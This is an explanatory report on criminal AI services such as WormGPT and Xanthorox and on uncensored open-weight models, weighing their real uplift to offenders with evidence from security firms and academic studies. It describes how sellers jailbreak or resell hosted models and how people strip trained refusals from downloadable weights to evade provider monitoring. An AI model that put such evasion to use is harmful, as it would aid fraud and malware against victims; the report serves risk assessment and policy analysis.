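# How much freely available and specialised uncensored AI models help criminals

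## Which kinds of AI tool are being compared, and how?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in answer to written requests. Offenders use them for much the same tasks as other people do, such as programming, writing and research. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, a survey by Cisco Talos, the security company Cisco's threat-research group, found that these tasks make up most of the features that sellers of criminal AI tools advertise. But offenders use them to produce different things, including ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

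Most AI developers try to prevent criminal use of their models. Much of the public argument is therefore about models that developers can't control, because anyone can download them or because somebody has removed the protections. How much those models add to crime depends on what else an offender could have used.

### Four kinds of tool

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that developers set during training and that determine how it answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so the public can use it only as a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and is reached through a website or app. The provider can therefore add safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse. Some are part of the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious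 patterns, and account bans. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. Cisco Talos describes an ongoing arms race between the people who find jailbreaks and the developers who block them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It usually comes with its trained refusals, but the provider's outer safeguards don't apply when someone runs it on private hardware. The developer also cannot undo the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites can delete their copies. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but determined ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

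An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of the supply of such models, uses the term for changes to refusal behaviour in the weights themselves, not the removal of a filter around the model. Users don't need the skill to make the change themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

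Criminal AI services, such as WormGPT, are paid products that sellers advertise to offenders as AI without restrictions.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. A criminal service may be an ordinary model under another name. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are abusing LLMs to help them with hacking activities* reports that variants of WormGPT ran on mainstream Grok and Mistral models. 10a Labs describes a legitimate company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it alongside well-known ones. 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among the public software projects that use the company's service or that model. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found forum users sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for the paid services. A single model can also change category over time. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI first let vetted security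 partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and finally published the weights.

Side by side, the four differ roughly as follows.

| Tool | Capability | Response to criminal requests | Cost and skill | Provider's power to monitor or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with safeguards | Includes the most capable models open to the public | Refuses some; jailbreaks defeat some refusals | Free or paid access; little technical skill for ordinary use | Strong: can watch use, change safeguards and close accounts |
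| Open-weight model as released | Ranges from weak to several months behind the best closed models | Usually has trained refusals, which others can remove | Free weights; small models run on a laptop, the largest need costly hardware and expertise | Almost none once users hold copies; hosting sites can delete theirs |
| Uncensored model | Depends on the open-weight model underneath, often a small one | Rarely refuses | Free weights; somebody else has usually done the alteration; same hardware needs | Almost none once users hold copies |
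| Criminal AI service | Depends on the model behind it, which the buyer may not know; some products do not work at all | Sellers promise no refusals | A fee, little technical skill, and a risk that the seller is a fraud | The seller can cut buyers off; if the service runs on a hosted model, that model's provider can cut off the seller |

Each row covers a wide range. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, looks at the ten most downloaded open-weight models and finds that their capabilities differ too much for a single judgement of risk. The skill column likewise depends on who is using the tool. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what others have prepared; skilled developers, who can modify a model on one machine; professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build it into larger systems; and well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing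 power rival those of an AI developer. They expect the danger from the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes so much hardware and expertise.

### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI tool than the same person would without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for AI trials with people, criticises leading organisations for using the word in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next.

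Suppose a fraudster wants a scam email that poses as a parcel company and asks for a small customs fee. If he is fluent in the victim's language and could write it unaided in ten minutes, a chatbot that produces it in seconds saves him ten minutes' work, which is the uplift for that email. A fraudster who does not know the language gains more, but even he could already use a translation program or copy an old scam. These existing tools and sources of information are the baseline for measuring uplift. Even a better email must still get past the spam filter and persuade the victim to pay.

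Marginal risk is the risk a tool adds beyond that of tools and information already available. If an ordinary hosted chatbot will write the parcel email, an uncensored model that can also write it adds almost no risk, even though either one saves the fraudster time. The same uncensored model might add much more risk for a task that every hosted model refuses and no website explains. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, with closed models and web search among the baselines. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six.

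One of the disputes behind that work shows that a model's ability to give dangerous information does not by itself establish how much the model adds to what a user could find without it. In October 2023 researchers at MIT examined what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight model about making pandemic pathogens. Their findings were ominous, and they urged policymakers to stop the weights of such models from spreading, but they had not compared the model's answers with what the same user could find online. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies that made this comparison. Stanford HAI's summary of the Kapoor paper (2024) reports that neither found a significant advantage for participants with a language model over those with the internet alone. Models have improved enormously since, so these results are poor evidence about the risk today.

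For some crimes the baseline is already strong. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, found that people with few skills got little use out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate there. The baseline also changes over time, because a capable model that is free to download becomes part of the baseline for the next release. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small additions can add up to a large increase in total risk.

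### Compliance without capability

Refusal rates alone don't show how useful each of the four tools is to an offender, because the answers also have to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an offender needs help with ten steps of a job. A capable hosted model refuses four of them and gets five of the other six right. A small uncensored model answers all ten but gets only three right, so it helps less. Most of the hosted model's failures are also refusals, which are easy to recognise, whereas a beginner may not notice that a fluent set of instructions is wrong.

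Many of the models people alter are small. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Cisco Talos observes that larger models generally give better results but need more powerful hardware. Talos says this limit, along with the many frauds among sellers of criminal services, leads many cybercriminals to use legitimate models instead.

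A weaker uncensored model is more useful to a criminal when the whole job depends on a step that a more capable model will not perform. In a later investigation of logs that hackers had left exposed, Cisco Talos found that one of them had abandoned a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Running an uncensored model on private hardware also avoids the risk that a provider will notice the misuse and close the account. Uncensored models can also become more capable over time, because people can alter each new open-weight model as it appears. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. An offender who can pay for the hardware may therefore be able to run a model that is capable and does not refuse.

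### Four kinds of evidence

Capability tests give a model a fixed set of problems and score its answers. They are relatively cheap and easy to repeat, and they allow direct comparison of a closed model, an open-weight one and its uncensored derivative. But they don't involve offenders, and Bengio and colleagues caution that test results alone do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. A model may do well on simplified exercises but badly on a real company's network. Tests can also underestimate risk. Tse and colleagues stress that ordinary tests of an open-weight model give only a lower bound on the worst it could do, because someone may later retrain it for harm. They want developers to test deliberately altered versions before release.

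Controlled trials with people measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI tool and compare the results. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference to the tool. If participants chose for themselves, those who used AI might simply be more able or more motivated. The findings apply to one model, one task and one type of participant, and better models are often available by the time the researchers publish.

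It is also getting harder to compare people who have AI help with people who don't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, lists several reasons. Search engines now include AI in their results, so a group with "only the internet" gets some AI help anyway, and participants may use a chatbot at home or talk to each other. These problems tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups. A small trial can also miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the researchers recruited too few people. STREAM also warns that incentives can change performance dramatically, which matters because a volunteer in a study has less to gain than a criminal.

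Some evidence of real use comes from offenders themselves. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. The exposed logs that Cisco Talos studied included prompt histories from machines running mainstream coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers, who were of all skill levels, relied mostly on closed models. Such evidence shows that offenders used a tool and what they wanted from it, but not what they would have managed without it. It also comes disproportionately from people who boast or are careless. The comparison of the four tools is further biased because a provider can see and report the misuse of a hosted model, while a model on somebody's own computer leaves no record with its developer. Uncensored models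 may therefore be more common in crime than this evidence suggests.

Crime statistics are the only evidence here that measures harm, but they are a crude measure of AI's part in it. The FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that "contained references to" AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figures may be too low. Of $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams, the FBI tied only $632 million, about 7%, to AI. Victims often cannot tell whether a machine wrote the message that fooled them, and Bengio and colleagues add that embarrassment keeps some from reporting fraud at all. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would not show which kind of tool the scammers used, or how much of the money they would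 have taken without it.

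## What do criminals get when they buy an AI service such as WormGPT?

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Access cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost around €5,000, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report from the security company Cato Networks. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021. The seller claimed to have trained the model further on malware and other criminal material but kept that material secret. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the claim only as an allegation.

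On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind WormGPT, and the sellers closed it the same day, blaming the publicity. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced 84 payments worth $28,325 to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September, a period that ends five weeks after the announced closure. At most 84 customers paid through those addresses in that period, which is few for such a well-known product.

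### The services of 2023

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington studied the market that grew up around WormGPT. They call a malicious service that runs on a large language model a "Malla". They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums by keyword and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised an AI service for crime, and these covered 14 different services.

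The team then obtained nine of the products. Two sellers supplied free copies, and the researchers bought the other seven. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. The seller of a product called DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. Their quality tests therefore cover nine services and exclude the two most famous, WormGPT and FraudGPT.

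None of the nine sellers had built a model. The researchers established this by reading the source code where they had it and watching the data that passed between each service and its users. For three services, they also trained a classifier that identified, with 87% precision, which of six candidate models had written an answer. Six services ran on OpenAI's hosted models, and one used an uncensored version of an open-weight model published by somebody else. The last two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were just jailbreak prompts.

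Three of the services that used OpenAI ran on its older Davinci models. Lin and colleagues class these models as uncensored because they would answer almost anything, but OpenAI still hosted and controlled them. When OpenAI retired them in January 2024, all three services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services were still usable.

To measure quality, the team took 31 requests from the sellers' own advertisements and put each one to every service three times. An answer had to pass a series of checks:

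- Malicious code had to be in the right format, compile (turn into a program that a computer can run) and escape detection by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.
- A phishing email had to look like an email, score as easy to read on a standard readability index and get past a commercial spam filter.
- A phishing site had to be valid web code, display in a browser and escape detection by VirusTotal.

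The last three columns of the table give the percentage of all answers that passed every check. The bottom row gives averages for 198 similar chatbots that the team found open to the public on two app-hosting platforms.

| Service | Price in 2023 | What lay behind it | Code | Emails | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67 | 25 | 100 |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63 | 13 | 33 |
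| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52 | 27 | 13 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52 | 67 | 13 |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak text | 22 | 0 | 13 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored open-weight model | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19 | 0 | 13 |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak text | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
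| Public chatbots (two platforms) | Open to the public | Mostly GPT-3.5 | 25 and 29 | 5 and 4 | 21 and 20 |

Price did not predict quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did much worse than Evil-GPT at $10. For malicious code, five of the nine services scored below the average public chatbot on either platform. Quality also varied among services that used the same underlying model. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, but their code scores were 67, 19 and 5. Much of the difference between products seems to have come from how often the model still refused or gave an unusable answer.

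The email and site scores are rough because only five of the 31 requests were for emails and five for sites, which makes about fifteen answers of each kind per service. WolfGPT led in emails partly because the test favours short messages. Its emails averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, and a shorter message contains fewer of the words that set off a spam filter.

Two security professionals examined 30 of the programs and 30 of the sites that had passed the checks, and found four of the programs and three of the sites harmless. The services did far worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular flaw in other software. The researchers requested exploits for two publicly known flaws and ran them against a real copy of the vulnerable system. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw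 or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 exploits succeeded on a training site built to contain simple weaknesses.

The phishing was not very convincing either. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults genuine messages, phishing from the AI services and phishing that predated GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing but only 69% of the older ones. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The AI emails relied heavily on urgent demands for account details, which people have learned to distrust. The researchers removed sender addresses and links, which often expose real phishing, so the test compares only the wording and design.

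Another comparison comes close to measuring marginal risk. The team collected 96 publicly posted jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5 and used them to request the same malicious code they had requested from the services. The services' code generally resembled the jailbreaks' output more closely than it resembled rival services' code, so a buyer could often have got much the same code for free. In one case, a service's program and a jailbreak's were identical except for the comments.

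The scores are out of date, because a service that resells a 2026 model can do far more than one that resold GPT-3.5, but the practice of reselling other people's models has continued.

### From WormGPT's imitators to Luciferus

After the original closed, other sellers took over its name. Simonovich got access to two chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025. Both wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. He then got both to produce information about their underlying models. The newer one's answers named Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The older one's hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and its answers included technical details that fit Mixtral's design. A chatbot's answers about its underlying model are weak evidence because its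 operator can dictate them, but the technical details make the Mixtral finding more solid.

In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions and cut off access, though he expected sellers to keep adapting. Mistral cannot do this with downloaded copies of Mixtral. Neither company answered The Record's requests for comment.

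Many others have used the WormGPT name for their own products. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review from the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho think it very unlikely that any of the newer products descend from the original. One group using the name was looking for investors and said it had already raised over $3 million from 147 of them, a figure the researchers doubt.

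WormGPT 4 appeared in September 2025 and was cheaper than its namesake, at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. The sellers advertised an AI without boundaries and would not say whether they were using somebody else's model. Unit 42 tested the service and did not identify the model. On request, WormGPT 4 produced a working script that encrypts the PDF files on a Windows computer, and a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline. Unit 42 calls the script "rudimentary" in a caption, but concludes that the product lets novices launch operations that once needed knowledgeable hackers. The test does not support that conclusion, because a ransomware attack also requires a way into the victim's network, and Unit 42 did not have a novice attempt an attack.

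Xanthorox's developer makes grander claims and charges more. He first announced it in October 2024 and charges $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra support and customisation. He describes it as a set of custom-built models that run on his own servers and do not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and says that it is for security research. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested these claims for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked for two pieces of code, one to run a concealed malicious program and one to disguise a web script, and found both effective and clearly explained. Xanthorox was a poor source of information. It could not access the internet, although its menu offered the option, and it lacked information about fairly recent software flaws. Its customisation seemed to consist of removing refusals and adding a flirtatious female personality.

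When the researchers asked Xanthorox what model it was, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's machines. Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in breach of its rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) later described Xanthorox as a service that is advertised as independent but relies on jailbroken commercial models. Sancho and colleagues suspect that the reliance on Gemini also explains why Xanthorox had no internet access, since browsing criminal sites through Google's systems might have exposed the operator.

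A service called Kriminal followed the same pattern in 2026. Its operators told potential buyers that it was not a jailbreak of somebody else's model. In *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, ThreatDown, another security company, found that the website's code listed Grok as the main engine. The chatbot also named Grok when asked. The code also mentioned Anthropic's Claude, but Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, points out that nothing else corroborates this and that the code does not show how the operators got access to it.

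Kriminal's paid plans run from $12.99 to $99 a month, for about 200 to 1,800 messages. The models named in its code included Grok 3 and Llama 3.3, which were already well over a year old, although ThreatDown presents the service as frontier AI for the price of a streaming subscription. The operators reported 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight per user, but nobody has verified these figures.

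The newest of these products, Luciferus, may mark a change, because its seller claims that it runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters and no moral restrictions. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found the advertisement in August 2026 and could not verify the claim. The researchers think, with low confidence, that Luciferus is a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of somebody else's computer, and it replied with source code and an explanation in Russian. They did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus complies with such requests, but not that its code works. The advertisement lists plans at $35, $55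 and $75 a month, but the product's website lists them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho had found no criminal service that ran a homegrown model on its own infrastructure. They argued that sellers rented models because training a competitive one takes enormous resources, and exploiting legitimate companies' investment is much cheaper. If Sophos is right that Luciferus is based on Alibaba's Qwen, its seller has not trained a model from scratch either, but Alibaba cannot cut the service off as Google could cut off Xanthorox.

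Nearly all the evidence about the later products comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and gain customers when people are worried. Simonovich's report follows its findings with a list of Cato products that would help. When ThreatDown announced a wider study in 2026, it warned organisations that they had about six months to prepare for the next generation of AI-powered attacks. The firms' specific findings on models and prices are more reliable than these forecasts. Google confirmed one of the findings, and several make the products look less impressive than their sellers claim. Trend Micro's researchers, for example, concluded that Xanthorox fell short of its advertising, which a company trying to frighten customers would not invent. But the firms mostly tested whether a product would comply with requests. Sancho and colleagues state that mainstream chatbots refuse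 all requests for malicious code, but they did not publish a side-by-side test of those chatbots and the criminal products, so their results cannot show what a buyer gains.

### Why people still pay

Convenience is the simplest explanation for why criminals keep buying products that seem to be mostly resold models when free alternatives exist. A subscriber gets a chat window that works straight away, and the seller has to find a new jailbreak when a provider blocks the old one. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Yael Kishon of the threat-intelligence firm KELA says such tools make cybercriminals' lives "much easier". The Malla results give this some support, because the best paid services were far more dependable than the public chatbots, which refused about half of all requests for phishing sites.

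Convenience has become a weaker reason to pay, though. Unit 42 also tested a free tool that took less than five minutes to set up and wrote phishing messages, ransom notes and basic attack scripts. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that this tool relied on commercial models, including DeepSeek and Gemini, although its developer advertised it as a custom-built model. Ease of use might justify $13 a month for somebody with no technical skill, but it hardly explains a price of $300.

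Lin and colleagues suggest that the services are also cheap compared with ordinary malware. The most expensive one they found cost $199 a month, while a ready-made worm (a program that spreads by itself) sold for $399. The prices aren't directly comparable, though, because the worm is a finished program, while the services write code that often failed to compile in the team's tests.

Privacy is the main selling point of Xanthorox, and Sancho and colleagues think the service's value to a customer depends largely on how much he cares about privacy. A customer who pays in cryptocurrency avoids opening an account with Google or OpenAI in his own name. But when the service runs on a hosted model, his requests still go to the company he is trying to avoid, under the seller's account. He must also trust an anonymous criminal not to keep a copy of them. Neither Trend Micro nor Sophos could verify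 the privacy claims of the services they examined. An offender who needed secrecy would do better to run a model on his own computer. Anonymity therefore explains the sales only if buyers believe the sellers' privacy claims.

Many buyers are probably misled about whose model they are paying for. The sellers of Xanthorox and Kriminal denied using other companies' models, and a buyer who knew the truth would have less reason to pay. Price and quality were also unrelated in 2023, which suggests that customers could not easily tell good products from bad ones. User reviews gave them some guidance, however. Four services in the Malla study had consistently favourable reviews, and three of those, DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, were among the four best at writing code. Some of the praise may be fake, but it matches the test results better than the prices do.

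Some of the trade is fraud, so a steady supply of advertisements is poor evidence that sellers keep producing working tools or that many people use them. Three of the ten services that Lin and colleagues paid for never arrived, and forum users complained that the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD had cheated them. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7, describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived scams or rebranded interfaces that exploit the hype. A seller who delivers nothing has no running costs and can start again under a new name.

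The appeal of these services seems to come more from convenience for beginners, buyers' ignorance and sellers' fraud than from any special ability. Rapid7 thinks some of the more expensive ones, which can cost thousands of dollars, are useful because they connect AI to phishing kits, ransomware and other criminal tools, but it gives no test results for them. At the cheaper end of the market, it finds that offenders often prefer free tools or stolen accounts with legitimate AI companies. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also describes sellers who offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok under their real names. For a criminal who wants a capable model, that may be a better purchase than the same model sold as WormGPT.

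## How common and how capable are uncensored models that anyone can download?

People can remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model, and many who do so publish the result. Most of what researchers know about these uncensored models comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, which shows a description and a download count for most of them. The site hosts thousands of uncensored models, a tiny share of its total. These figures are much better evidence of how available the models are than of their use in crime.

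### How researchers found more than 11,000

Three of the four researchers behind the Malla study later carried out the first systematic study of uncensored models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Lin and colleagues could not test every model, because Hugging Face held more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing them all, at ten minutes or more each, would take over 13 years. They also could not rely on the descriptions, because uploaders often leave out whether a model has safeguards.

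They instead used the models' ancestry, since a model's page often names the older model it came from and the data used to train it. If the older model is uncensored and the data contain harmful answers, the new model is probably uncensored too, even if its page does not mention refusals.

The team gathered 17,104 models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They added 1,309 training datasets and built a network that linked two items if one was made from the other. They labelled 2,436 of the models, half of them uncensored, along with 171 of the datasets, and trained a machine-learning system to predict the rest. For each model, the system used its description and those of its neighbours in the network. It classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

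The system correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. But those labels came from the models' own descriptions, which may be wrong. The researchers therefore also put 55 harmful requests to 84 models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests on average, and the censored ones 23%. For requests about malware, they answered 89% and 30%. Lin and colleagues take this to confirm that all 84 were uncensored, although those models still refused nearly a third of the requests on average. The researchers also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers may have been evasive or useless.

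About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. That leaves roughly 3,000 distinct models. 10a Labs later used a different method and found a similar split of 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies.

Other counts rely on the labels that uploaders give their models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched these labels for a long list of words. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a figure for models altered by one popular method. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer, gives a figure for models with any of three common tags.

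| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models classed as uncensored, including copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered originals, plus compressed copies | 3,471 + 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one popular method | Over 6,000 |
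| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |

The figures for 2026 are lower but cover fewer kinds of model, so they don't show that uncensored models became rarer. NPR's figure for 2024 was only about 600. In late 2025, a developer released a tool that automates the removal of safeguards. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards.

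Hugging Face as a whole has also grown a lot. A scan in November 2026 covered 3.27 million public model pages (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The 6,500 tagged models would be about one in 500 of those.

### Why downloads do not count criminals

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper content filtering, whether or not it ever had any. The uncensored models in the study averaged 15,461 downloads each, 25 of them passed a million, and the most popular had almost 20 million. The ten most downloaded account for nearly half of all the downloads in the study. At least seven of those ten were original releases from ordinary AI developers, not models that someone had stripped of safeguards. One of the seven was GPT-J, the model behind the first WormGPT.

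Sokhansanj's search terms mainly find altered models, and the total is much lower, at 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 pages. One ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million by itself. Five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's total. Compressed copies made up almost half of the pages but only a tenth of the downloads, so many of the models in the headline counts are copies that few people use.

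Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. The same person downloads a model again to run it on a new machine, or on a rented server that starts afresh each time, while a single download can supply a website with thousands of users. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on five other hosting platforms as well, where downloads don't add to Hugging Face's count.

Most importantly, the figures don't measure how people use the models. The uploaders' descriptions give a rough idea of intended uses, and crime is not prominent among them. Uploaders described 3,446 of the 11,598 models as suited to adult role-play, 2,369 to adult storytelling, 807 to unrestricted coding and 413 (less than 4%) to offensive cybersecurity. That last category includes the work of professionals who test their clients' defences. But an offender could also use a general-purpose model, and the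 descriptions would not reflect that use.

### Evidence of use in malicious applications

Applications built on uncensored models are better evidence of use. Lin and colleagues examined 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and confirmed that 52 ran on uncensored open-weight models. They identified the models from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. They also found 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub.

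The researchers' results support a much smaller number than the "hundreds of malicious applications" they describe. They judged most of the GitHub applications benign and only 14 malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling. Of the web applications, 43 met their definition of malicious, which includes adult role-play that is legal in many countries. Just ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. However, one role-play service with over 14,000 active users had hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse.

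10a Labs searched GitHub more widely and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. An AI model classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its classifications. The category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that exploited the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

On three criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and the other twelve mostly gave advice on building them. Offenders know about these models, but the listings do not show how many used them successfully.

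### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, ConductAtlas' archived copy of the rules. The clause does not mention missing safeguards. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for attacks, so the platform has to decide when an unrestricted tool becomes a criminal one.

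An uploader who advertises a model for attacks makes that decision easier. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. But the same person's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another altered GLM-5.3, and so did models that other uploaders advertised for attacks. One of those uploaders claimed to have tested a model by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others, so it is unclear what rule it follows.

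Hugging Face depends heavily on complaints from users. Its *Moderation* guide explains that anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion. Lin and colleagues state that Hugging Face had flagged 17% of the uncensored models in their study as violations of its policy, but they appear to have mistaken a content warning for a finding that a model breaks the rules. The flag reads "Not For All Audiences", and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as a tag that helps people avoid violent and sexual content they did not ask for.

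GitHub's rules are more openly permissive about security tools. They allow material for research into malware and software flaws, even though criminals could also use it, and GitHub presumes good intentions.

One account that had published 936 compressed copies is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its models, but 10a Labs says that other copies of them are still circulating. Three accounts are responsible for 52% of all the compressed versions. 10a Labs therefore expects changes among these redistributors to affect supply more than action against the many people who make the originals would.

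People who look for uncensored models may become victims themselves, like the customers of fraudulent criminal services, because some model files contain malware. In November 2026 a researcher found five files on Hugging Face that contained a Windows remote access trojan. Faisal reports that the largest of the campaigns behind them offered two "uncensored" models, and that people had downloaded the five files 2,428 times before the platform disabled them.

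### Willing to answer, but able to?

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for the unaltered ones. For harmful instructions, a category that included phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than three-quarters. GPT-5 graded the replies, and on a sample of 300, its grades for whether the model had complied almost always matched Sokhansanj's.

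The two groups contained different models, so some of the gap may have other causes. Lin and colleagues also compared altered models directly with the models they came from, and the gap was just as wide. The original models answered 13% to 21% of harmful requests, and the altered versions answered 68% to 78%.

All of these figures measure whether models comply with requests, not whether their answers are correct. Lin and colleagues had other AI models score how harmful each reply was, but a reply can look very harmful and still be wrong. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance had little to do with size, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied about as often as ones with 70 billion.

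There is less evidence about how removing safeguards affects a model's general ability, though it rarely breaks the model outright. About 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither. Sokhansanj concludes that users can remove safeguards without giving up capability, and cites earlier experiments in which scores on general tests did not fall substantially. But Sokhansanj did not run such tests on these 20 models, and the low rate of garbled replies does not prove that the other replies were as accurate as before. A small loss of accuracy would be easy to miss in a conversation but could still spoil a long technical task.

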